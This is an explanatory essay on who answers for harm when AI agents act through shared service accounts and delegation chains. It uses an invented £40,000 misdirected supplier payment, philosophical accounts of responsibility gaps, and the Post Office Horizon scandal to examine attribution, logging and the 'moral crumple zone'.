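# Responsibility for actions taken through shared credentials and chains of AI agents

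## How an action passes through shared accounts and chains of AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans, uses tools and acts in repeated steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, place orders and update records, and an agent can do these things only through an account on the relevant system. Several people and programs often share that account, and the agent often passes part of its task to another agent, which may belong to a different company. The system's records may then show a change without showing who made it or on whose behalf, and if the change did harm, it is unclear who should be held responsible.

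Philosophers and political scientists knew a version of this problem long before computer accounts existed. When many people in a large organisation contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. AI agents add to this difficulty, partly because of how computer systems identify users and how little those systems record.

### Accounts, credentials and logs

A computer system identifies accounts because it has no direct way to recognise people. Each account has permissions, which are the actions the system allows it to take, such as reading invoices or changing a supplier's address. To use an account, a person or program presents a credential, a secret or token that identifies the account and its permissions. A credential can be a password, but programs usually present a long string of characters called a key, or a temporary token.

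Each time someone uses the account, the system adds an entry to its log, typically with the time, the account, the action and whether it succeeded. The entry names the account because the system has no other information about who is acting. If two colleagues share the password, the log records the work of both under the same account name.

A service account belongs to a program or system rather than a person. For example, a payroll program may use one to send salary payments to the bank at night. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million software identities, a broader category that includes service accounts, which found that companies had 144 of them for every human identity. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes the typical service account as having stable credentials, broad permissions and a program behind it whose behaviour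 is known in advance.

That last feature used to make thin logs tolerable, because if one fixed program is the only user of an account, an investigator can read the program to find out why it did what it did. Reading an agent's code will not explain why it changed a particular record on a particular occasion. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop in which the program plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats, so each step depends on the outcome of the last. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

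### How an agent comes to hold a credential

An organisation can give an agent its own credential. This can be an account for that agent alone or a workload identity, which the computing infrastructure issues to a running program after checking what the program is and where it runs. A workload identity proves that a trusted process is connecting, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about what the process will do next.

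Employees now build agents inside customer databases and project trackers, and these agents often run on the employees' own credentials, according to Markovic's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026).

Or the agent can use a shared credential, meaning one that more than one person or program uses, so the system treats them all as one actor. Teams do this mostly to save time, because someone has to request a new account, decide what it may do and look after its credential, while an existing account is ready to use. Bradshaw imagines a team with a tight deadline to launch a purchasing agent. The team reuses a service account that already has broad purchasing permissions, and two weeks later auditors find orders outside policy and altered supplier bank details. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for software, also says that borrowed accounts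 let teams move quickly but weaken the link between identity and action.

A survey by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), gives some idea of how common shared credentials are. It covered nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that three in ten gave agents "the same credentials as any other API client", meaning any other program that calls an API. This could mean either a key that the agent shares with other programs or a separate key of the ordinary type. About four in ten had yet to decide how agents should identify themselves and log in, and about a third of the companies had given every agent its own identity.

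Companies that design the API before the software around it were more likely than others to keep an inventory of their agents and to name an owner for each. But 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not work this way at all. Pogorelec links the sharing to the number of agents these companies run. This is only a correlation, and respondents from the first group of companies were disproportionately executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do day to day.

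A smaller survey put the question more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, worked with Aembit to survey more than 200 organisations on how they represent an agent's identity when it performs an action. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives the answers:

| How the organisation represents the agent | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
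| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because many organisations use several methods side by side. The 43% is therefore the proportion of organisations that put at least some agents on shared accounts, and the proportion of agents on such accounts could be much lower or higher. In the same survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish people's actions from agents' actions, according to Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026).

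Aembit sells a remedy for the problem it measured, which is a reason to treat its exact numbers with caution. But the Cloud Security Alliance found a similar pattern when it surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, this time with the identity company Strata. Shared service accounts were again among the three most common ways for agents to log in, along with fixed API keys and plain usernames and passwords. Strata is also a vendor, but these very different samples all suggest that sharing is ordinary practice in a large minority of organisations.

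### An invented example: the supplier payment

In an invented case, Dana, an accounts clerk at a manufacturing firm, asks her assistant agent to clear the backlog of supplier queries. The assistant agent hands the task to an agent belonging to an outside company that the firm pays to handle supplier correspondence. That agent cannot change the firm's records, so it hands part of the work to a payments agent in the firm's own finance department.

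The payments agent works through a service account called svc-finance. Two other agents and two administrators use the same account with the same credential. One of these agents matches invoices to orders and the other drafts monthly reports, while the administrators log in when a failed payment needs fixing by hand.

Somewhere between Dana's request and the finance system, a query about a supplier has turned into an instruction to replace that supplier's bank details. The payments agent enters the new details, which are wrong. A few days later the firm pays a £40,000 invoice into a stranger's account and cannot get the money back.

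The route from Dana through the assistant agent and the other company's agent to the payments agent is a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which a task passes before someone or something carries it out. Dana, or the firm that employs her, is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Suppose that nobody kept the messages between the agents. What remains is one line in the log of the finance system:

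```
2026-11-03 14:22:07  account=svc-finance  action=update_bank_details  supplier=4471  result=success
```

An investigator can learn from this line that the change took place, when it took place, and that svc-finance had permission to make it. She cannot learn:

- which of the five users of svc-finance made the change, or whether it was a person or a program;
- who asked for it, and whether the request came from inside the firm;
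- what Dana originally asked for, and how the task altered from one handoff to the next;
- where the new bank details came from;
- whether anybody with authority over supplier records approved the change, or whether the account's permission was the only check;
- that another company's agent took any part in it.

The finance system allowed the change, but that permission is likely to mislead. Aembit observes that a system may be able to confirm that an action was authorised without showing whether a person or an agent initiated it. Here, somebody had decided, perhaps years ago and before the firm had any agents, that svc-finance could change any supplier's bank details at any time. That decision doesn't show whether anyone wanted this supplier's details changed on this day.

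Dana's name appears nowhere. Unless she comes forward or someone asks what the assistant agents were doing that afternoon, the investigation will probably begin with the two administrators, because they are known to use the account.

### Acting for and acting as

The firm could have set up the payments agent so that the log would include Dana's name. There are two ways to do this, and they leave very different evidence.

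An agent acts as someone when the record shows only the other party. Security engineers call this impersonation, and the word implies no bad intent. Had the payments agent logged in with Dana's own credential, the line would read:

```
2026-11-03 14:22:07  account=dana  action=update_bank_details  supplier=4471  result=success
```

An agent acts for someone when the record shows both parties, an arrangement called delegation. Had the payments agent used a credential of its own, together with proof that it was working on Dana's behalf, the line would read:

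```
2026-11-03 14:22:07  actor=payments-agent  on_behalf_of=dana  action=update_bank_details  supplier=4471  result=success
```

The line that names only Dana is in one respect worse than the original. An investigator who sees svc-finance at least knows that she does not know who acted, but with `account=dana` she has a real employee's name and no reason to doubt it. Dana will have to explain a change she never made and may never have heard of. Bradshaw warns that binding a human identity to an agent can blur accountability in this way and also break procedures that rely on a person being present, such as a request for extra approval.

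The line with both names tells the investigator which agent to examine and which person to question. But it does not establish that Dana wanted the bank details changed, since she asked only for somebody to clear the queries. It also omits the two agents in between. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one program act with a user's permission, handles a single step of delegation well but has no way to chain several.

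The original svc-finance entry is a case of "acting as", or impersonation. The payments agent acted as svc-finance, a shared account that doesn't belong to any particular person. The record omits the agent, as always happens with impersonation, and here it doesn't identify a person either.

### Causal attribution and principal attribution

The firm wants to know which agent or step caused the £40,000 loss, and on whose authority the agents acted. These questions are easy to confuse. In their August 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government's industry department, Reid and colleagues call answering the first causal attribution and answering the second principal attribution.

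For the firm, the causal question is where the wrong bank details entered the chain. The question about the principal is whether the payments agent was acting on the authority of Dana, the other company, an administrator, or nobody. Answering one question may not answer the other. If the missing messages turn up and show that the other company's agent copied the details from the wrong supplier's letter, the firm will know the cause. It still won't know whether Dana's request extended to bank details, or who had allowed an outside agent to give the payments agent instructions. Similarly, if Dana says she started the task, the firm will know who set it but not which agent introduced the error.

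Attempts to identify what caused a harm can fail because the record of the chain is incomplete, or because the decisive step is hard to pick out even from a complete record. Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping can deal with both problems. They also describe a harder case, diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause the harm and no single step is decisive. In that case, only the participating agents taken together can count as the cause.

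A chain that crosses from one company into another can be hard to trace because each company logs its own agents and nobody can match the two sets of records. The other company's log might show that its agent forwarded task 88213 at 14:21, but the finance system's entry has no task number. The two entries are a minute apart and probably belong together, but that is weak evidence for a £40,000 claim against a contractor.

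Principal attribution fails, on the account that Reid and colleagues give, when the investigator has identified the agent at fault and cannot trace it back to an accountable principal. They describe three ways in which this happens:

- **Shared credentials.** The agent acts through a service account that several principals share, or that has no link to any principal. This is the position of the payments agent on svc-finance.
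- **Multi-user agents.** The agent serves several principals, and the organisation does not record which of them each task was for. If the payments agent had its own account but took requests from Dana and eleven colleagues, the log would name the right agent and still say nothing of Dana.
- **An identity-infrastructure gap.** The organisation's identity systems do not properly link agents to accountable principals. Every log might give the other company's agent a unique name, for instance, while no register shows who at that company is in charge of it.

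The shared credential fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because the scheme starts from an agent the investigator has already identified. On svc-finance she often cannot identify one. She cannot tell the payments agent from the invoice-matching agent, or either of them from an administrator, so the shared account damages causal attribution as well. In the other two failures, she at least has an agent's name to start from.

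Reid and colleagues consider the simplest setting, in which one organisation governs every agent involved. They regard all three problems as gaps in that organisation's controls, and hold that mature standards already contain the technology to close them. For Otsuka and colleagues, the central accountability gap is that no deployed standard exists for verifying authority across several handoffs. They can both be right about Dana's firm, which could give the payments agent its own account this week but cannot, by itself, make another company's agent pass on Dana's name and the limits of her request to the finance system.

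## What it is to be answerable, and what a responsibility gap is

The firm that lost £40,000 will ask who is responsible, and the answer depends on what it means by "responsible". Someone can help cause a loss without doing anything wrong, and a company can owe compensation even when nobody in it deserves blame.

### Five senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart sorted the main meanings of "responsibility" in the 1960s. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to cases involving AI.

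Causal responsibility means being one of the causes, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues borrow a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose again that the other company's agent copied the bank details from the wrong supplier's letter. Dana's request, the copying error, the payments agent's update and the old decision to let svc-finance change any supplier's details were together enough to misdirect the next payment. If any one of them had been missing, the others would not have been enough. All four are therefore causes, though few people would blame Dana for asking somebody to clear a backlog.

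Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. If the firm's head of finance has the job of keeping supplier records correct, she has that responsibility before anything goes wrong, even if she never handles a record herself.

A person is answerable for an act when others can rightly ask her to explain and justify it. The question need not be hostile. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts from everyday cases, such as friends asking why you were late or why you turned down a job. Dana is answerable for her request in this sense, and she may have a good answer.

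Blameworthiness requires a fault, such as malice or carelessness. Liability is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The law decides who is legally liable, but *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) also describes a moral liability for damages, a moral duty to compensate the victim, and distinguishes it from blame.

Adding two facts to the example shows how much these can differ. One of the administrators had noticed earlier wrong changes to supplier records and told nobody, and the other company's contract requires it to pay for its agent's mistakes.

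| Sense | On whom it falls in the example |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Dana, the agents in the chain, whoever gave svc-finance its permissions |
| Role responsibility | The head of finance |
| Answerability | Dana for her request, the head of finance for how the firm runs the account |
| Blameworthiness | The administrator who kept quiet |
| Liability | The other company |

People easily move from identifying a cause to assigning blame. Porter and colleagues warn that when an AI system fails, people tend to focus on the human causally closest to the failure, typically the one who was supposed to intervene, and overlook others. They note that NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues think this goes too far, since nobody can investigate an accident without discussing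 causes. On svc-finance, the two administrators are the most exposed to being blamed in this way.

### Bovens on accountability

A person can be answerable even if no one is in a position to make her answer. Accountability also requires someone who is in that position. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain what it did and justify it. The forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and consequences may follow for the actor.

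The actor can be an individual or an agency (Bovens 2005), so it could be either the head of finance or the other company. The forum can be a particular person or body, or something looser, such as the general public. For the lost £40,000, the forum might be the firm's auditors, its board or a court.

The obligation to explain starts with saying what the actor did, what procedure it followed and what resulted. After a failure, the actor often has to justify its conduct too. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls this whole step of explaining and justifying "answerability". The forum then needs the power to ask questions, which an auditor lacks if she receives only a finished report and has nobody to ask about it. The forum also needs standing to pass judgement, for example by finding that the firm should never have let svc-finance change bank details unchecked. Bovens writes that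 the actor *may* face consequences, so a forum that hears a good explanation and imposes nothing has still held the actor to account.

Suppose a manager at the other company set up the agent that misread the letter. She is the right person to ask about the mistake, so she is answerable for it. But unless the contract gives the firm's auditors a right to question her, she can ignore their emails and is not accountable to them. She may still be accountable to her own employer, whose interest in the answer is different.

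If someone asks the payments agent why it changed the details, it will generate an explanation, possibly a fluent one, but it has no evident obligation to do so. It is also hard to say what would count as a consequence for the agent. The firm can switch it off, but that doesn't clearly hold it to account, since the firm could do the same to a faulty printer.

### Whether an AI agent can itself be responsible

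List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, developed from earlier work by the philosopher Philip Pettit and from a book that the two wrote together:

- Moral agency: the entity pursues goals on the basis of beliefs, can make judgements about whether its choices are right or wrong, and can be guided by those judgements.
- Relevant information: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
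- Free choice: it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

List takes each condition to be necessary and all of them together to be enough. The part about beliefs and goals is easy to satisfy. By List's definition, an entity needs only some representation of how things are, some goal, and a capacity to act on both, so even a thermostat can qualify. Many animals qualify too, but we don't hold them responsible because, as far as anyone can tell, they cannot judge that an action is wrong and refrain from it for that reason.

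There is a respectable case that some present-day AI agents can do that, at least some of the time. Given an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details with no supporting document, a language model can state that the change would be improper, give reasons and decline to make it. List sees no conceptual reason why sophisticated robots could not meet the conditions in future. He also allows that a company can meet them if it has procedures for making judgements about right and wrong and for acting on them. A company has no feelings, so his conditions cannot require them. If an agent's assessment of an instruction reliably changes what it does, it is hard to see what more List could require of it than he requires of a company.

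Most philosophers disagree. According to Porter and colleagues, the standard view is that AI systems are not moral agents because they lack something essential, whether sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons of their own. On this view, the model that declines the instruction has produced the words of a moral judgement without making one. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* makes a point that bears directly on List's conditions: even if machines had the relevant control and knowledge, they would still not seem to qualify as moral agents, and it is hard to understand what holding a robot responsible would mean in practice.

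The two sides disagree about companies as much as about machines. Porter and colleagues accept that anyone who denies AI moral agency because it lacks a mind cannot grant it to corporations that also lack one. They respond that a corporation's moral agency is nothing more than the agency of its members, who do have minds. List cannot give this answer, because he thinks some organised groups are agents over and above their members. People who share his view of companies therefore have a strong reason to leave open the possibility that machines can be moral agents, and those who find that possibility absurd have a reason to reconsider their view of companies.

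In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) seeks a middle position. He looks for ways people might hold AI systems responsible, but concedes that these will fall short of the robust responsibility we ascribe to one another.

Little depends on settling this for the supplier payment. The payments agent received the new bank details from another agent and, we assume, had no access to the letter they came from. It therefore fails the information condition, even if it passes the other two. It could not repay the £40,000 either, because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot be liable. Porter and colleagues also worry that people and companies can shed their own moral duties by talking of transferring them to a machine.

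*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's work, reports that he would have regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or some party has agreed to take on the liability. The comment argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous because of the technical difficulties and because there are other ways to check an AI system's quality.

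### Matthias's argument

If the machine cannot be responsible, the people around it seem the obvious candidates. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines they are not responsible either. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives.
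2. The makers of a learning machine lack this control, because the machine changes its own rules while in use.
3. The operators lack it too, because they cannot predict what the machine will do and often cannot supervise it.
4. The machine is not itself a bearer of responsibility.
5. So, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody is responsible.
6. Society will not give these machines up, so it has to deal with the gap.

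Matthias thinks control of an ordinary product passes from maker to user through the operating manual, from which the user learns what to expect. In his example, if you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no one expects candles to do that. This division of responsibility breaks down with learning machines. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually settle on short average waits, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the system had altered its own parameters since leaving the factory.

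Operators also lack control when the machine works too fast for them or when they don't know enough to check its output. One of Matthias's cases is a system used to detect lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. An expert could restore control by checking each diagnosis, but the system would be unnecessary if an expert were available.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning during use. Most agents built on language models do not retrain themselves as they run, so his second premise does not literally fit them. They are still hard to predict, because each step depends on the outcome of the last. The makers and users of the payments agent could not have predicted what it would do with an instruction garbled by two handoffs, and that is probably enough for Matthias's argument to apply.

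The first premise makes responsibility depend on whether a person had control. Tigard rejects this. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he argues that responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace his position to P.F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of resenting, forgiving and demanding explanations determine who is responsible. On the older view, a person's capacities make her responsible, and it is right to hold her responsible because she already is. If Strawson is right that the practices come first, a lack of control does not by itself create a responsibility gap, because people can adjust what they ask of one another and can ask for an explanation where blame would be out of place.

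Practices can be wrong, which is a difficulty for Tigard. Oimann and Tollon ask what would follow if most people began to hold young children morally responsible. It would be absurd to conclude that the children were responsible. Defenders of the Strawsonian view usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting. But a manager deciding whether it is fitting to resent Dana will soon have to ask what she knew and could have prevented, which brings back Matthias's questions. Tigard's reply seems stronger for answerability than for blame, because the firm can ask Dana to explain her request even if she had little control over what happened to it.

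Another reply is that responsibility does need control, but the operator has it. Johannes Himmelreich, as reported by Oimann and Tollon, argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon may have no control over a particular harm and still control the *risk* of that harm. This argument carries over well to the firm. The head of finance could not have known which wrong details an agent would enter, but she could have required a phone call to the supplier before any change took effect.

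Königs disputes the conclusion that nobody is responsible. He imagines an engineer whose self-driving vehicle injures bystanders after she sent it out with no effort to foresee or reduce the dangers. She could not predict or control what it did, but she is still to blame because she was negligent. Königs concludes that a gap can open only where nobody was negligent, reckless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in gaps to specify the remaining cases.

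He also denies that any remaining gap would be much to worry about, and so disagrees with Matthias's last step. People would still have an incentive to take care, despite the usual fear that they would stop without responsibility, because careless people stay open to blame, claims for compensation and punishment. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody is a contradiction, like a calamity nobody minds. The dispute seems to be partly about the word "gap". Königs remarks that if the definition included the idea that someone *ought* to be responsible, he would deny that gaps exist.

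Königs's reply depends on knowing what counts as careless, and that is unsettled for AI agents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this objection to a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges that sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Engineers have standards for bridges, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI is the question in dispute. If the head of finance were accused of negligence for putting the payments agent on svc-finance, she could say that shared accounts are common and that she did what many others do. That would not be a very good defence, since a common practice can be careless, but it is no longer obvious that she falls under Königs's exception.

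### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias found only one of several responsibility gaps. They also deny that learning machines created the problem, because bureaucracies and corporations can cause harm that nobody can be blamed for, even without AI. They sort the gaps by the kind of responsibility that is missing.

The gap Matthias described is the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. One example is the crash of a partly automated car. The driver, the manufacturer, a software supplier, a machine-learning firm, other drivers whose data trained the system, and several public agencies were all involved, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen or prevented the crash. Victims may then go without compensation, and people may look for a scapegoat.

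A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient why she reached it. Dana similarly cannot explain how a request about queries led to a change of bank details.

The public accountability gap concerns government. Systems have replaced officials who once decided cases in person, and the real decisions are now made by programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors that could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems they ran for American states. If Dana worked for a city council, a supplier asking why its money had gone astray could also be left without an explanation.

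The active responsibility gap concerns the duty to prevent future harm. Some people don't realise they have this duty, like the manager of a technology company who sincerely believes that the side effects of her products are not her concern. Others know their duty but lack the training or strength to carry it out, like soldiers whose superiors pressure them to use a new weapon unlawfully.

### Gaps in evidence, norms and assignment

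A firm that wants to close a gap also needs to know why the gap exists. In an evidential gap, someone is responsible but the evidence does not show who. In a normative gap, all the facts are known but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. In an assignment gap, nobody had the duty to prevent the outcome or answer for it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly replaces the single concept of a responsibility gap with "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

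As an example of an evidential gap, suppose an administrator changed the supplier's details and the payments agent was not involved. The firm's rule is to telephone the supplier first, but she was in a hurry, skipped the call and typed in the details from a fraudulent email. She is at fault on any theory, yet the log shows only svc-finance, and both administrators deny making the change.

Matthias gives a clear example of a normative gap that involves no learning machine. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm hides the ground, each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Everybody knows what happened, but Matthias holds that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss.

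Even if everybody had taken proper care, the supplier payment would be harder to dismiss as bad luck than a natural disaster. List notes that "responsibility gap" may be a misnomer for a freak stampede in a town centre in which neither the pedestrians nor the police nor the local government did anything wrong, since we don't look for a culprit after a natural disaster. But the money would have gone to a stranger because agents were carrying out a task that people had set them, for the benefit of a firm that had chosen to use them. That makes it more reasonable to demand that someone answer for the payment than for a storm. The same demand can go unmet in a large organisation when every contributor has a good excuse, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed in 1980 as the problem of many hands.

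Assignment gaps are more ordinary. For example, the finance department might think IT looks after svc-finance, because it is a system account, while IT thinks finance does, because of the name. Nobody's job description includes checking the changes that agents make to supplier records. After the loss, each department can truthfully say that the check was not its job. Porter and colleagues treat having a relevant role as a necessary condition of both liability and moral accountability, so on their account neither can arise where nobody has that role.

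Often, whoever put the payments agent into service should have settled who would check its work, and so is answerable. But in a firm where employees set up their own agents, it may have been nobody's job to settle this. The case also differs from that of the technology manager who overlooks a duty she has, because here the firm never created a duty to check the agent's work. Even the most conscientious employee would not find it in her job description.

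A perfect log would record every message the firm handled, the person or agent behind every action, on whose behalf each one acted, and the source document for every figure. It would include the name of the administrator who skipped the phone call, so the evidential gap would be gone.

The same log would not help in the technician's case, because the facts there were never in doubt. Oimann and Tollon argue more generally that making AI systems transparent and tracing every link between cause and effect would not solve the problem. A complete history of the bank details might show only that each person acted sensibly on what she knew.

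Records can still help with later cases by changing what people know. If the log shows that the other company's agent misread three letters in October, the head of finance cannot claim in November that a fourth mistake was unforeseeable. Carrying on without a check would then be careless, and Königs's engineer would be the right comparison. The log comes too late for the first mistake, but the firm can decide in advance who will bear such a loss, for instance in its contract with the other company. Königs doubts that it is always unjust to make people pay for damage they caused without being responsible for it.

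The perfect log would also not settle the dispute between finance and IT. It would show that an agent changed the details at 14:22 and that nobody reviewed the change before the invoice fell due. It could show who should have reviewed the change only if the firm had already assigned that job to a particular person.

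## Whether the account holder answers for what is done under the account

If the firm never decided who should check the agents' work, it may fall back on the simpler rule that whoever holds a credential, or lends it to someone else, answers for every act done with it. The rule is easy to apply because every log entry includes an account name, and it gives people a reason to guard their passwords.

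### The argument and four cases to test it

Spelled out, the case for the rule goes like this:

1. The holder controls access to the account, because she can keep the credential secret, change it or have the account closed.
2. She knows that other people or programs might misuse the account.
3. She accepted terms that make her responsible for everything done under it.
4. Anyone who controls a risk, knows about it and agrees to bear it must answer for the result.
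5. So the holder answers for every act done under the account.

Four variations on the supplier payment challenge the first three premises. In each, the wrong bank details end up in the finance system.

| Case | Did the holder control access? | Did she know the risk? | Did she accept the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief breaks into the firm's password store and logs in as Dana | No | Only as everyone does | Yes |
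| Dana goes on leave and lends a colleague her password so that he can look up invoices | Yes, until she lent it | Yes | Yes, and she probably broke them |
| The firm orders its administrators to share svc-finance with three agents | No | Often | Yes, to keep the job |
| Dana lets her assistant agent log in as her to answer queries, and it changes bank details | Yes, but not what the agent did | Partly | Yes |

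Controlling access to an account is not enough to control what people do with it. In the theft, Dana controlled neither. If she had left the password on a sticky note, she would be at fault for that, but the thief would still be responsible for the theft. The administrators have little control either, because if one of them changed the credential for svc-finance, three agents would stop working and she would probably get a reprimand. With five users, it is also unclear who the account holder is. The best candidate is the firm, which created the account and told people to share it.

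Suppose one of these administrators has warned her manager twice that svc-finance is unsafe. She now knows the risk better than anybody, so under the second premise, her knowledge counts against her. That seems backwards, because knowing about a risk should count against someone only if they can do something about it, and she has done what she could.

Contract terms can settle who pays, but only within limits. US federal law caps what a credit-card holder owes for unauthorised charges at $50, whatever the contract says. People who lend their cards get less protection. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had given his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held the cardholder liable because he had authorised the use by handing over the card. A court could reason the same way about Dana and an agent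 that exceeds its instructions, though the cardholder, unlike Dana, could try to get the money back from his associate.

The case for the rule is strongest when the account holder has lent out the password. Dana chose to give hers to a colleague, knew that he could do more with it than look up invoices, and had promised to keep it secret. She owes the firm an explanation for sharing it. But if her colleague then redirects a supplier's money to himself, that is a separate act, which he committed knowingly. A rule that made Dana answer in his place would give dishonest people a strong reason to borrow passwords.

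These cases are still consistent with a narrower principle, that an account holder is responsible for how she kept, lent or delegated her credential, and for harm she could have foreseen and prevented. It also makes sense to question her first, since she may know who else had the password, but this only obliges her to explain what she knows. A firm demands much more if it treats the account name as proof against her unless she can show otherwise, and she may have no access to the evidence that would clear her.

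### The Post Office and Horizon

British subpostmasters were in that position for years. They run local branches for the government-owned Post Office, mostly as self-employed contractors. From 1999 the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, meaning that a branch held less money than its accounts recorded, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

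The standard contract made subpostmasters responsible only for losses they caused through carelessness or error, and for losses their assistants caused. But in practice, the Post Office treated nearly any shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt.

In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a High Court case brought by a group of 555 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert, edit and delete transactions in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the version of Horizon that branches used until 2010, staff could insert transactions that looked as if the subpostmaster had made them. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could do this.

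An entry under a subpostmaster's identifier therefore proved only that the system had stored a transaction under that identifier. A bug or a Fujitsu engineer might have put it there. Fujitsu held fuller audit data, but subpostmasters could not consult it themselves. Fujitsu's logs of its own most powerful users were also incomplete. For years they recorded that someone had logged on but not what that person did, so nobody could later establish how often staff had altered branch accounts.

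The Post Office could have asked for better evidence but often did not. An earlier High Court judgment in the *Post Office Group Litigation* describes one such case. Mrs Stubbs, whose MP had intervened for her, said the Post Office had promised a full investigation. As far as the judge could tell, it consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". He did not accept that this was an investigation in any normal sense.

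Some of the evidence that most damaged the Post Office at the Horizon trial came from its own side. According to Computer Weekly, the testimony of Fujitsu's chief architect on the Post Office account hurt the Post Office's case so badly that its closing submissions attacked his accuracy. Mr Justice Fraser had "grave concerns" about evidence from Fujitsu employees and said he would send a file to the director of public prosecutions.

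By then, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and some had gone to prison. Others had lost their savings or their homes making up shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office settled with the 555 claimants in December 2019 for about £58 million, most of which went on legal costs and litigation funding. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of Horizon's false shortfalls.

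On the account-holder argument, the subpostmasters should never have been the default suspects. They did not control access, because Fujitsu's staff could get in without them. They could not have known about the risk, because the Post Office told them it did not exist. Individual logins, which many organisations require, would not have protected them, since other people's changes could appear under a subpostmaster's own identifier. Dana would have the same problem with a log entry that reads `account=dana`. Before anyone accuses her, the firm should show that no other person or program could have produced that entry.

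### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person takes the blame and the system's reputation is protected.

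One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot, which normally did most of the flying, disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and made serious mistakes. Much of the public discussion stopped at those mistakes, but Elish thinks it should also have covered how the automation had left the pilots so badly placed to take over.

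Porter and colleagues warn that after a failure, people tend to blame the human causally closest to it, even if nobody planned for that person to take the blame. Elish adds that designers and managers can create this position in advance by leaving someone formally in charge of a process she can no longer control. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that companies often do this with approval steps. The company can point to a required human review if anything goes wrong, but the reviewer may not have the information, time or power to refuse. They also note that people in this position often spend their days correcting the system's smaller errors, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

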